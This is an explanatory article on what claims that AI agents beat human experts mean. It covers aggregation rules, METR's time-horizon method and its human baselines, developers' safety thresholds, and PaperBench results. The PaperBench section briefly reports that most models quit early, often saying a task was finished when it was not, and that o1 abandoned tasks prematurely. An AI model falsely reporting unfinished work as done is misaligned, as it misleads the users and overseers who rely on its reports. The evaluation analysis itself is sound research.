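# Comparing AI agents with human experts on long, open-ended tasks: what "better than experts on average" means

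## What a claim to beat human experts on average leaves open

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. It can spend hours writing a program, running it, reading the error messages and trying again. Researchers compare agents with human experts by giving both the same task, scoring their work and reporting which side did better. The public often hears only that the agent beats human experts on average.

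Many of these comparisons use open-ended tasks, which, unlike long division, have no single right answer and nearly always leave room for a better result. For example, an engineer who cuts the running time of a program that trains a language model from an hour to forty minutes might cut it to thirty with another day of work. A run is one complete attempt by an agent. Baseliners are the people whom researchers pay or recruit to attempt the same task. The human baseline is the number that researchers take from the baseliners' attempts and compare with the agent's. It can be a mean, a median, a best score or a completion time.

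A claim that an agent beats experts on average depends on four choices that usually go unstated: which people attempted the tasks, what budget each side had, how the researchers scored the work, and how they combined the scores across people and tasks. Changing any one of these can move the same agent from ahead of the experts to behind them.

### The four choices

The word "expert" can refer to very different groups of people. One chapter of Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the report on capabilities and safety published with the model) uses two such groups. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice virology questions that include images, expert baseliners averaged 0.221 and the model scored 0.58. On a task in designing RNA sequences, the comparison group is 57 people whom the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has tested since 2018, "drawn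 from the leading edge" of the American labour market for machine learning in biology. The average expert can score low on a hard test, so a model can beat that average by a wide margin and still get many questions wrong, as Mythos 5.1 did on about four in ten of the virology questions.

A budget is the limit on time, money or computing for an attempt, and people and agents use it differently. An engineer works through eight hours in order and learns along the way. An agent's eight hours can be one long run or sixteen parallel runs of thirty minutes, and if the researcher matches the two sides on cost instead of hours, the agent may get hundreds of runs. The researcher must then choose between reporting the average of the runs and reporting best-of-k, the best score among k attempts. Suppose an agent scores 1.0 in one run out of ten and 0 in the rest. Its mean score is 0.1, but its expected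 best-of-16 score is about 0.81, because the chance that at least one of 16 runs succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁶. A user can expect the best-of-16 score only if they can tell the good runs from the bad ones, and otherwise can expect the mean.

Scoring is simple when a task has only two outcomes, but few open-ended tasks do. Partial credit is a score between failure and full success, which can come from a rubric (a list of points that a grader ticks off) or from a continuous measure such as running time. Because one task yields minutes and another yields error rates, researchers often convert both into a normalized score, which places two reference solutions at fixed points, typically 0 for the starting solution and 1 for an expert's:

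normalized score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

Suppose a training program takes 100 minutes at the start and an expert's reference solution takes 40. A version that takes 55 minutes scores (55 − 100) / (40 − 100) = 0.75, and one that takes 30 minutes scores about 1.17. A score above 1 means the attempt improved on that particular reference solution. The attempt may or may not improve on what most experts would have produced, depending on who wrote the reference and how long that person had.

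The claim also leaves open how the results are combined. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number, so one extreme score moves it. The median is the middle score when the scores are ranked, and it doesn't change if the highest or lowest score becomes more extreme. A percentile gives a position in the group. For example, three quarters of the people score at or below the 75th percentile. The win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which the agent's work scores above a person's, or in which judges prefer it. Researchers have to combine results twice, once across the people who attempted each task and once across the tasks, and they can use a different rule each time.

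### Three claims that sound alike

"Better than experts on average" can mean at least three things: that the agent's mean score is higher than the experts' mean, that the agent beats a randomly drawn expert more than half the time, or that it beats the best expert. The third is the most demanding, and an agent that achieves it on every task also achieves the other two. But either of the first two can be true without the other. If three experts score 0, 0.7 and 0.7, their mean is about 0.47, so an agent that scores 0.5 is above the mean but loses to two of the three. If the experts score 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0, their mean is about 0.53, so the same agent is below the mean but beats two of the three.

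An invented example with two tasks shows how some of the statements can be true while others are false. Three experts attempt each task. The agent always scores 0.5 on task A and 0.65 on task B.

| | Experts' scores | Experts' mean | Experts' median | Best expert | Agent | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0, 0.2, 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| Task B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 1/3 |
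| Average of the two tasks | | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.575 | 1/2 |

The agent's mean is (0.5 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.575 and the experts' is (0.4 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.55, so it is true that the agent outperforms human experts on average. But if we pick a task at random and then one of its experts at random, the agent wins exactly half the time. On task A it beats the experts who scored 0 and 0.2 and loses to the one who scored 1.0, and on task B it beats only the expert who scored 0.6. The best experts on each task average 0.9, and the agent scores 0.325 lower on average. These results would mean something very different to a company deciding whether to replace its strongest engineer than to one deciding whether to hire an engineer from a pool of unscreened applicants.

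The agent's lead comes entirely from task A, where it scores 0.1 above the expert mean, while on task B it scores 0.05 below. It is ahead on task A mostly because one expert scored zero. A zero can mean that the task was too hard, that the expert misread the instructions, or that a computer crashed partway through, so whoever runs the study has to decide which zeros count.

The figure of 0.9 may not describe any one expert. If the same person scored 1.0 on task A and 0.8 on task B, 0.9 is that person's average. But if the person who scored 1.0 on task A scored 0.6 on task B, their average is 0.8, and no expert averaged 0.9. An employer would get 0.9 by always knowing in advance which expert to choose for each task.

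Other reasonable rules, applied to the same attempts, give other verdicts:

| Rule | Agent | Experts | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, all attempts | 0.575 | 0.55 | Agent |
| Mean of the two tasks' medians | 0.575 | 0.45 | Agent |
| Median of all six expert attempts together | 0.575 | 0.65 | Experts |
| Mean score without the attempt that scored 0 | 0.575 | 0.65 | Experts |
| Share of attempts that reach 0.5 | 100% | 67% | Agent |
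| Share of attempts that reach 0.6 | 50% | 67% | Experts |
| Mean score, task B counting three times as much as task A | 0.61 | 0.63 | Experts |
| Mean score, task B rescaled so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.8 becomes 1 | 0.5 | 0.53 | Experts |
| Better of two randomly drawn experts | 0.575 | 0.75 | Experts |

The two rows with medians differ only in the order of the steps. Taking the median within each task first gives 0.2 and 0.7, which average 0.45. Pooling all six attempts gives 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, which have a median of 0.65. If a report gives "the median expert" without the order of the steps, readers can't tell which of the two numbers it is.

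The comparison depends just as much on the pass mark. The agent's average includes partial credit for steady, middling work on task A, but that work is worthless to a client who would throw away anything scoring below 0.6. At that pass mark, the experts succeed in four of six attempts and the agent succeeds on one of two tasks. If the pass mark is 0.5 instead, the agent succeeds every time.

Even a plain average weights the tasks, since it counts a two-hour task as much as a two-week one. In this example, the experts lead if task B carries more than two thirds of the weight, which would happen if a researcher weighted tasks by length and task B took three times as long. Normalization has a similar but less obvious effect. Rescaling task B's scores so that the range from 0.5 to 0.8 becomes 0 to 1 makes the agent's small deficit there count for more. This rescaling doesn't change the win rate,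 because the order of the scores within the task stays the same. But the win rate ignores the size of the gap, so an agent that loses by 0.01 gets the same mark as one that loses by 0.9.

The last row applies best-of-k to the experts too. When an agent makes several runs and keeps the best, a fair comparison might be with the best result from several experts. If two experts are drawn at random and the better result counts, they score 0.73 on task A and 0.77 on task B. Experts and agents whose scores vary widely gain a great deal from second attempts, but the agent in this example would gain nothing because it always scores the same.

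### Human comparisons in developers' safety thresholds

Developers use results like these to judge how dangerous a model is. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which capabilities would call for extra protection and how it plans to notice them in time. One of these capabilities is AI research, because a model that does the work of AI researchers could speed up the development of its successors.

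The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines a level that a model reaches when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" at Google working to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. The definition specifies both the comparison group and the budget, which headlines about experts usually omit. Google recommends "exceptional security" against theft for a model at this level. The company would also have to write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways.

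Google uses early warning evaluations to watch for the dangerous level and compares the results with an alert threshold. A model that crosses the threshold gets a closer examination, because a later model might reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier test of this kind. Google used five of the seven machine-learning research tasks in the benchmark RE-Bench, leaving out two that need internet access. It gave the model 32 hours per task, split into 16 two-hour attempts. It normalized the scores against a human-written solution and took the human results from the original RE-Bench study. To estimate a best-of-16 score, Google made 24 runs, repeatedly drew random sets of 16 from them, and kept the highest score in each set. It used the mean for one task because the agent could not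 see its scores there and so could not have picked its best attempt. Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the others. Its overall score was "substantially below the alert threshold".

Because RE-Bench covers a narrow part of what AI researchers do, Google considers a model unlikely to speed up AI progress much as long as it scores low on the benchmark. A high score would not show that the model could speed up progress, since it might still fail at everything the benchmark leaves out. Best-of-16 is a cautious choice for a warning system because it shows the agent at its strongest, so an error is more likely to be a false alarm than a missed warning. In a product announcement, the same choice would make the product look better than it typically is.

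Google used an even more generous rule for cybersecurity, making between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 challenges designed for experienced professionals under this rule, which put it over the alert threshold, though it completed none of 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks. The rule fits the danger Google is trying to measure because an attacker can usually try again, but the results are little evidence of whether the model would beat a professional if each had one attempt.

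In biology, Anthropic compares its models with several levels of human performance. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it treats a virology score as notable once it reaches the expert baseliners' average, the 0.221 given above. To meet the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, a model would have to replace "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Mythos 5.1 scored far above the expert average on the virology questions, but the biologists who worked with it gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and none of the experts rated it at the level of a world leader. A third-party summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, includes a comparison between these two levels. According to *Section 2*, that model's mean performance on the Dyno task exceeded the 75th percentile of the human participants.

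Anthropic's thresholds for AI research are not test scores. In September, the company gave two reasons why Mythos 5.1 had not reached them: it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI, and the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones". Anthropic chose to emphasize senior staff in this comparison, so a model could replace many junior researchers before the answer changed.

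The question came into dispute in November 2026, when the system card for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 again put the model below the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic has sped up by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. He also quotes comments in the card by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reports that the model solves "a clear majority" of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work, but thinks it unlikely that the model can fully automate Anthropic's AI research.

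One day after the date on that card, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold after all. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains why the two documents are compatible. Anthropic's policy applies when the company will "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress in one year, and the company based its decision on future models. Zvi thinks Mythos 5.2 should already count, because an interval that reaches 2.28 cannot rule out a factor of 2. That objection is reasonable if the threshold is meant to be cautious, though most of the probability is below 2.

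Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's researchers had access to internal material, but they disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Published comparisons between agents and people on long tasks are among the few pieces of evidence whose methods outsiders can examine.

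## METR's time horizon: human completion time as the yardstick

The best-known measure for comparing agents with people is METR's time horizon. METR times people on each task rather than comparing scores, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the agent usually works several times faster.

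Whether a model with a 16-hour horizon can do what an engineer does in two working days depends on which people METR timed, which of their attempts it counted and what it accepted as success. Readers easily take the horizon as a statement about experts because METR gives it in hours of human work.

### From timed people to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are 66 single-step questions that take seconds, such as which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. One of these, which takes people 56 minutes, is to work out the rules for converting data between two formats from examples, then write a program that does the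 conversion. The seven tasks of RE-Bench, the benchmark behind Google's warning test for Gemini 3 Pro, count as eight hours each.

METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average as baseliners for the longer tasks. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour, another finishes in four, and a third gives up after five, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, because the failed attempt is excluded.

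Each agent then attempts every task about eight times, and METR marks each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, the pass mark on HCAST is the target score that the baseliners were trying to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours, so a pass on those few tasks does mean that the agent matched the human average.

The last step fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from nearly certain success on short tasks to nearly certain failure on long ones:

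p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR knows t and the pass rates, and chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, x is zero and p is 50%.

Suppose the fit gives h = 2 hours and β = 0.6. A four-hour task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so x = −0.6 and the agent has a 35% chance of completing it.

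| Task length | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar drop in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

METR estimates the error in the horizon with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws families of similar tasks at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each family and runs within each task, and refits the curve. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the horizon would move if the suite had contained other tasks of the same kind.

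### How conventions for human times move the result

The formula depends only on the ratio of h to t, so if every task's length goes up by 25%, the horizon also goes up by 25%, even though the agent passes no more tasks. According to a METR note on the method's limits, using the arithmetic mean of the baseliners' times would have about this effect. In the example above, the arithmetic mean of one hour and four hours is 2.5 hours, while the geometric mean is 2 hours. METR prefers the geometric mean because people's times differ by ratios, with someone twice as fast as usual about as common as someone twice as slow. The geometric mean also predicts the agents' success better.

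Failed attempts are a bigger problem. The baseliners succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR leaves out the failures when it calculates task lengths. Kwa and colleagues say that working out how people's chance of success grows with time on each task would take far more attempts than was practical. They also say that many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to models, because they lacked the right expertise, got interrupted or got bored.

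Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. Someone who quits after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish, and survival analysis, a statistical method for durations that were cut off, could use that information. METR therefore thinks leaving out failures understates the agents' horizons, especially on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed.

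The principled reason is only partly convincing, because agents give up too. METR's researchers categorized 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that the agent had abandoned the task prematurely in half of them. METR counts those runs against the agent but excludes people who give up from its data.

Many tasks have no usable human time, either because nobody attempted them or because nobody succeeded. A METR researcher estimates the length of these tasks, sometimes with an expert's help. The original suite had 21 of them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share at 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite that METR adopted in 2026. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated times. To limit costs, METR did only as much timing as it thought it needed to establish the trend.

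These estimates are rough. In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling choices, METR compared them with real completion times where it had both, and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. For a single person's attempt, the factor is about three. With this much noise, the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are probably shorter than recorded, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Omitting failures has the opposite effect, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

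METR can tolerate errors of this size because it mainly wants to know how fast horizons grow. In the 2025 paper, horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling about every seven months. If all the human times were wrong by a factor of two, the line on the chart would move up or down but keep its slope. The same error would matter more for a claim that an agent beats experts at eight-hour tasks, because those could really be four-hour or 16-hour tasks.

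### The baseliners' own time horizon

Kwa and colleagues also applied METR's method to the baseliners, counting their failures as it counts an agent's, and got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. They had expected about eight hours, because they paid baseliners for at most eight hours on a task. A task's length is roughly the time a typical successful person takes, so about half of the people who could do an eight-hour task should finish it within eight hours.

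METR thinks 1.5 hours, which o3 already exceeds with its 110 minutes, is an artificially low figure for experts, and it blames its own payment scheme. To get as many successful attempts as possible, it paid contractors in a way that encouraged them to guess quickly or quit early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. When METR's researchers reviewed the attempts, they also saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their ability.

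The 1.5 hours therefore reflect the baseliners' incentives as well as their ability. That is a good reason to treat the number as a lower limit, but it doesn't establish the eight hours that METR expected. Some of those who quit early might have failed anyway, and METR could find out how many only by paying people to keep going.

### Newcomers and maintainers

Besides motivation, familiarity with the work might help experts do better than METR's baseliners. METR tested the effect of familiarity using five recent issues (requests to fix or add something) from its own code. It compared how long an issue took the staff who maintain that code with how long it took outside contractors. The maintainers then graded the solutions as they would a colleague's.

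There are only four pairs of times. The maintainers took 5, 20, 5 and 5 minutes, and the contractors took 81, 113, 69 and 93 minutes on the same work. The contractors therefore took 5 to 18 times as long. The smallest ratio probably understates the gap, because that contractor's solution scored only 0.25 out of 1 and the maintainer's scored 1.

METR also gave the issues to three AI models of the time. Their success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, and lower than the maintainers' times would predict. One issue, which required simple comments in ten files, took the maintainers less than five minutes, but the models failed in all of about 30 runs. The contractors were unfamiliar with the tools ("what is DVC?"), while the models knew the tools but got lost in the larger codebase. Kwa and colleagues concluded that a time horizon corresponds better to the work of someone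 new to a project than of someone who knows it.

Four small issues from one repository are too few to give a reliable conversion rate, but a second check gives a similar result. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bugs in public software, with time estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR had contractors attempt four of the tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus has a horizon of about 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, using the benchmark's estimates as task lengths, and more than six minutes on METR's tasks, using METR's times.

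If newcomers also took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on long tasks, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take a maintainer roughly 50 minutes to three hours. The ratio may well be smaller, because METR designs its tasks to need little background knowledge, and because a newcomer who spends two days on a project learns the code along the way.

tuesdaybornwhale, in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, objects that this design removes the very advantage people have in their jobs, and wants METR to time people who know the project on tasks where that knowledge helps. Anyone who wants to know whether agents can replace a company's engineers needs that comparison. For someone about to hire a freelancer for a self-contained job, newcomers are the right comparison group. METR makes the same distinction in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier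 AI Models*, where it compares its baseliners with new hires and freelance contractors.

Apart from their familiarity with the project, the baseliners' skill also affects how long they take. METR believes that they are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes its tasks look shorter, but that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the sample "exceedingly small" and biased towards METR's peers. The sample is small, at about four attempts per task. If METR's peers are unusually fast, the bias lowers the agents' horizons, so this objection doesn't show that the horizons are inflated. Still, given these problems with the sample, nobody can say whether the human times describe the median engineer or one near the top.

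### Comparing success rates at each task length

A 50% horizon uses the same success rate at every task length, although people also fail more often as tasks get longer. On a curve fitted to METR's data, the human baseliners succeed at only about 22% of 16-hour tasks. One proposal therefore drops the fixed 50% and compares the agent's success curve with the human one. The new horizon is the task length at which the curves cross, with the agent succeeding more often than people on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. This measure is closer than METR's to what "better than experts on average" suggests.

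If we measure t in minutes and write each curve as x = a − b × log₂ t, the crossing point is:

log₂ t = (a for the agent − a for people) / (b for the agent − b for people)

For OpenAI's GPT-5, a is about 4.1 and b about 0.58. For the baseliners, they are about 2.55 and 0.39. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 137 minutes and the baseliners' is 98, so GPT-5 is ahead by METR's measure. But the curves cross at 269 minutes, about four and a half hours, and the baseliners succeed more often on longer tasks.

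METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, at 4 hours and 49 minutes. The model's curve crosses the baseliners' at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The crossing point is so far out because the two curves fall at almost the same rate, and the calculation divides by the difference in b, which is only about 0.02.

Now suppose that better-motivated people would succeed at half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, and that their success on the very shortest tasks stays the same. The curves then cross at about 36 minutes. The success rates behind both results look far less dramatic:

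| Task length | Claude Opus 4.5 | METR's baseliners | Better-motivated people (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 85% | 74% | 82% |
| 1 h | 71% | 57% | 74% |
| 4 h | 53% | 38% | 63% |
| 8 h | 43% | 29% | 56% |
| 16 h | 33% | 22% | 50% |

Claude's figures are the same in both comparisons. Claude leads the actual baseliners by 11 to 15 percentage points at every task length in the table. Compared with the better-motivated people, it is slightly ahead at 15 minutes, slightly behind at one hour and far behind at 16 hours.

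The 800,000-year figure is an artefact of two nearly parallel curves. If people's success rate at 16 hours were 30% instead of 22%, the crossing point would drop to a few days. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so no data could support either number. A small change to either curve could also move the 36-minute crossing point a long way, because the curves stay within about three percentage points of each other from 15 minutes to an hour.

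The assumption that stronger motivation would help people most on long tasks also needs testing. It is plausible, because boredom and better-paid alternatives matter more over a day than over ten minutes. But if stronger incentives also improved people's results on short tasks, Claude might not outperform them at any task length. Claude's curve is also uncertain, with a 95% interval for its 50% horizon that runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

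The proposal is right that 50% success has no special connection with human performance. It also shows that METR's existing data are not enough to determine whether Claude Opus 4.5 was better than experts on these tasks, because the answer changes with the assumed effort of the baseliners, which METR itself considers too low. Readers would learn more from a table of success rates at each task length, with error bars for both agents and experts, than from any crossing point.

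### The 2026 horizons and the limit at 16 hours

In early 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". Mythos Preview was the last model on the chart for that 228-task suite.

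To locate the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, some that the agent usually completes and some that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to fix an upper limit. When a model gets this close to the end of the suite, the shape of the assumed curve decides much of the result. METR's March analysis shows how far other reasonable choices move the figure for Opus 4.6:

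| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| Correction for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, counterintuitively, crediting the model with more successes shortens its horizon. The model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve falls more steeply and the 50% point moves back to shorter tasks.

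The estimate drops on private tasks almost entirely because they exclude a handful of public RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can matter in a suite this small. The correction for errors is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out that the true effect is zero. Even so, all the alternatives in the table are lower than the published figure, but within its wide interval.

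### Why a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean beating experts at 16-hour tasks

An agent fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon. Whether that beats experts depends on how often they fail at the same tasks, which the horizon doesn't measure. The agent's failure rate is more than twice the 22% rate of METR's baseliners and equal to the rate assumed for the better-motivated people. Maintainers who know their own code might succeed nearly every time.

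The 50% is also an average over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer with a particular task can't assume a 50% chance of success, and running the agent again wouldn't help with the tasks it always fails. Marcus criticised the reaction to the Mythos result on similar grounds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that 50% is a low bar and doesn't show whether anyone can rely on the model. METR agrees that some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, and says it would need a much larger and better task suite to measure horizons at 99%.

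The tasks are unusually tidy. They are self-contained, a program can grade them, and in most of them a single mistake doesn't ruin the attempt. Kwa and colleagues rated them on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear scoring or a changing environment. The average task had about three, whereas writing a good research paper would have nine to 15. Among tasks of equal length, each additional kind of messiness lowered the agents' success rate by about eight percentage points. Horizons can be much shorter in other fields. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that agents also manage far shorter tasks in the companies' own research work than METR's chart suggests. Those data cover different tasks, so they don't show that METR miscalculated, but they are evidence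 against treating its horizons as a measure of everyday work.

Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI model. When METR gave the files in a search task meaningless names, people's completion time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had led o1 to search for a phrase that didn't match the report's actual name. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task in the suite from the models' results and compared it with human time. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Researchers can also use such difficulty estimates to rank tasks that nobody has timed.

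Under pass or fail scoring, an expert whose solution to an open-ended task is far above the pass mark gets no more credit than an agent that just reaches it. The time horizon also leaves out cost, which usually favours the agent. In the 2025 paper, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth as much as an engineer's time would have. An agent can therefore be worth using on tasks where it fails more often than people do, which is why a different measure, the expenditure horizon, compares agents and people at equal budgets.

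METR has begun to address the shortage of long and open-ended tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks, for which METR estimated the human times, and tasks that depend on judgment. In one judgment task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

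## Replicating research papers and a timed hiring test: how the time limit can decide the winner

METR's method times people on a task and marks each agent run as a pass or a fail. Researchers can also give people and agents the same number of hours and measure how far each gets. That suits open-ended tasks, because unfinished work still earns a score, but the winner can depend on how long the time limit is.

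OpenAI compared an agent with machine-learning researchers this way in 2025, and the researchers were ahead after 48 hours. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had beaten every applicant on a two-hour hiring test. The models and tasks differed, but in both cases people did better against the agent when they had more time.

### How PaperBench awards partial credit

Replicating a machine-learning paper means rebuilding its experiments from the written description and getting the same results. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) set agents this task in *PaperBench*, using 20 papers that a leading conference singled out in 2024. They estimate that each paper would take an expert at least several days to replicate. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors. It may browse the internet but not look at the authors' code. It submits its own code with a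 script that runs all the experiments. OpenAI then runs that script on a fresh machine, so that graders can tell real results from numbers the agent copied from the paper.

OpenAI wrote a rubric for each paper together with one of the paper's authors. The rubric is a tree that divides the replication into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The grader marks only these smallest requirements, the leaves, as pass or fail. Every score higher up is a weighted average of the scores directly below it:

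score of a branch = sum of (weight × score) for the items below it / sum of their weights

Some leaves check whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether its output matches a result in the paper. If the rubric had only the last type, an agent would get no credit until it reproduced a result, and most attempts would score close to zero.

The drawback is that a failed replication can score well. Suppose a paper claims that a new training method makes fewer errors than the standard one on five datasets, and a submission does the following:

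| Branch (weight) | Requirement | Weight within branch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (3) | Code for the new method is correct | 2 | Pass |
| Code (3) | Code for the standard method is correct | 1 | Pass |
| Code (3) | Code for counting errors is correct | 1 | Fail |
| Running (2) | The new method finishes training | 1 | Pass |
| Running (2) | Both methods run on all five datasets | 1 | Fail |
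| Results (1) | The new method makes fewer errors, by about the reported margin | 1 | Fail |

The code branch scores (2 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75, the running branch 0.5 and the results branch 0. The whole submission scores (3 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6, or about 54%, although it provides no evidence about whether the new method works. If the results branch had a weight of 4 instead of 1, the same work would score 36%.

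Real PaperBench scores are similar. Only 566 of the benchmark's 8,316 leaves check results, although their weights affect the score more than their number. The best human attempts passed 72% of the code requirements (by weight), 20% of those for running the code and 9% of those for matching results. For OpenAI's o1, averaged over all 20 papers, the figures were 42%, 7% and 1%. Most of the human score of 41% overall comes from code that the grader judged correct, so it doesn't mean that people replicated four papers in ten.

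The grader is an AI model, because an expert would need tens of hours to grade each submission. Starace and colleagues compared its marks with those of human graders using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that is 1 if all the marks agree. The grader scored 0.94 on matching results but only 0.72 on code, where both the AI agents and the human experts earned most of their credit.

### People overtook the agent after a day

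OpenAI recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one, at universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. It collected three attempts to replicate each of four papers, and assigned people to the papers they felt most confident about. The recruits worked part-time over four weeks and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After the first week, OpenAI graded the attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue.

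One of the four remaining attempts ended after 24 hours. On the other three papers, people averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 26.6%.

These numbers compare the best of three people with the average of o1's runs. Taking the best of o1's three 12-hour runs on each of the 20 papers raises its average from 24.4% to 29.8%. A similar gain on the three papers would bring o1 to about 32%, still well behind the best human attempts. But the average participant may not have beaten o1. OpenAI stopped the weaker attempts after a week, so nobody knows what they would have scored after 48 hours of work.

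The software around the model also made a large difference to its score. In OpenAI's basic setup, o1 averaged 13.2% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 21.0%. Most models quit early, often with a message that the task was finished. OpenAI then removed the option to quit and prompted the models to work one step at a time, which raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%. OpenAI used this second setup for the comparison with people.

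OpenAI graded o1's work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours, and took snapshots of the participants' work too. o1 led at first because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, while people were probably still reading the paper. After that its score barely rose. Over all 20 papers, tripling the time from 12 to 36 hours added only 1.6 percentage points. People kept improving slowly and overtook o1 after 24 hours. If OpenAI had stopped the comparison after the first few hours, it would have reported that an agent beat the best of three researchers.

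METR had found the same pattern in its 2024 study of RE-Bench, the set of research tasks that Google later used in its warning test. According to Starace and colleagues, the agents in that study did better than people at first, but people overtook them with more time.

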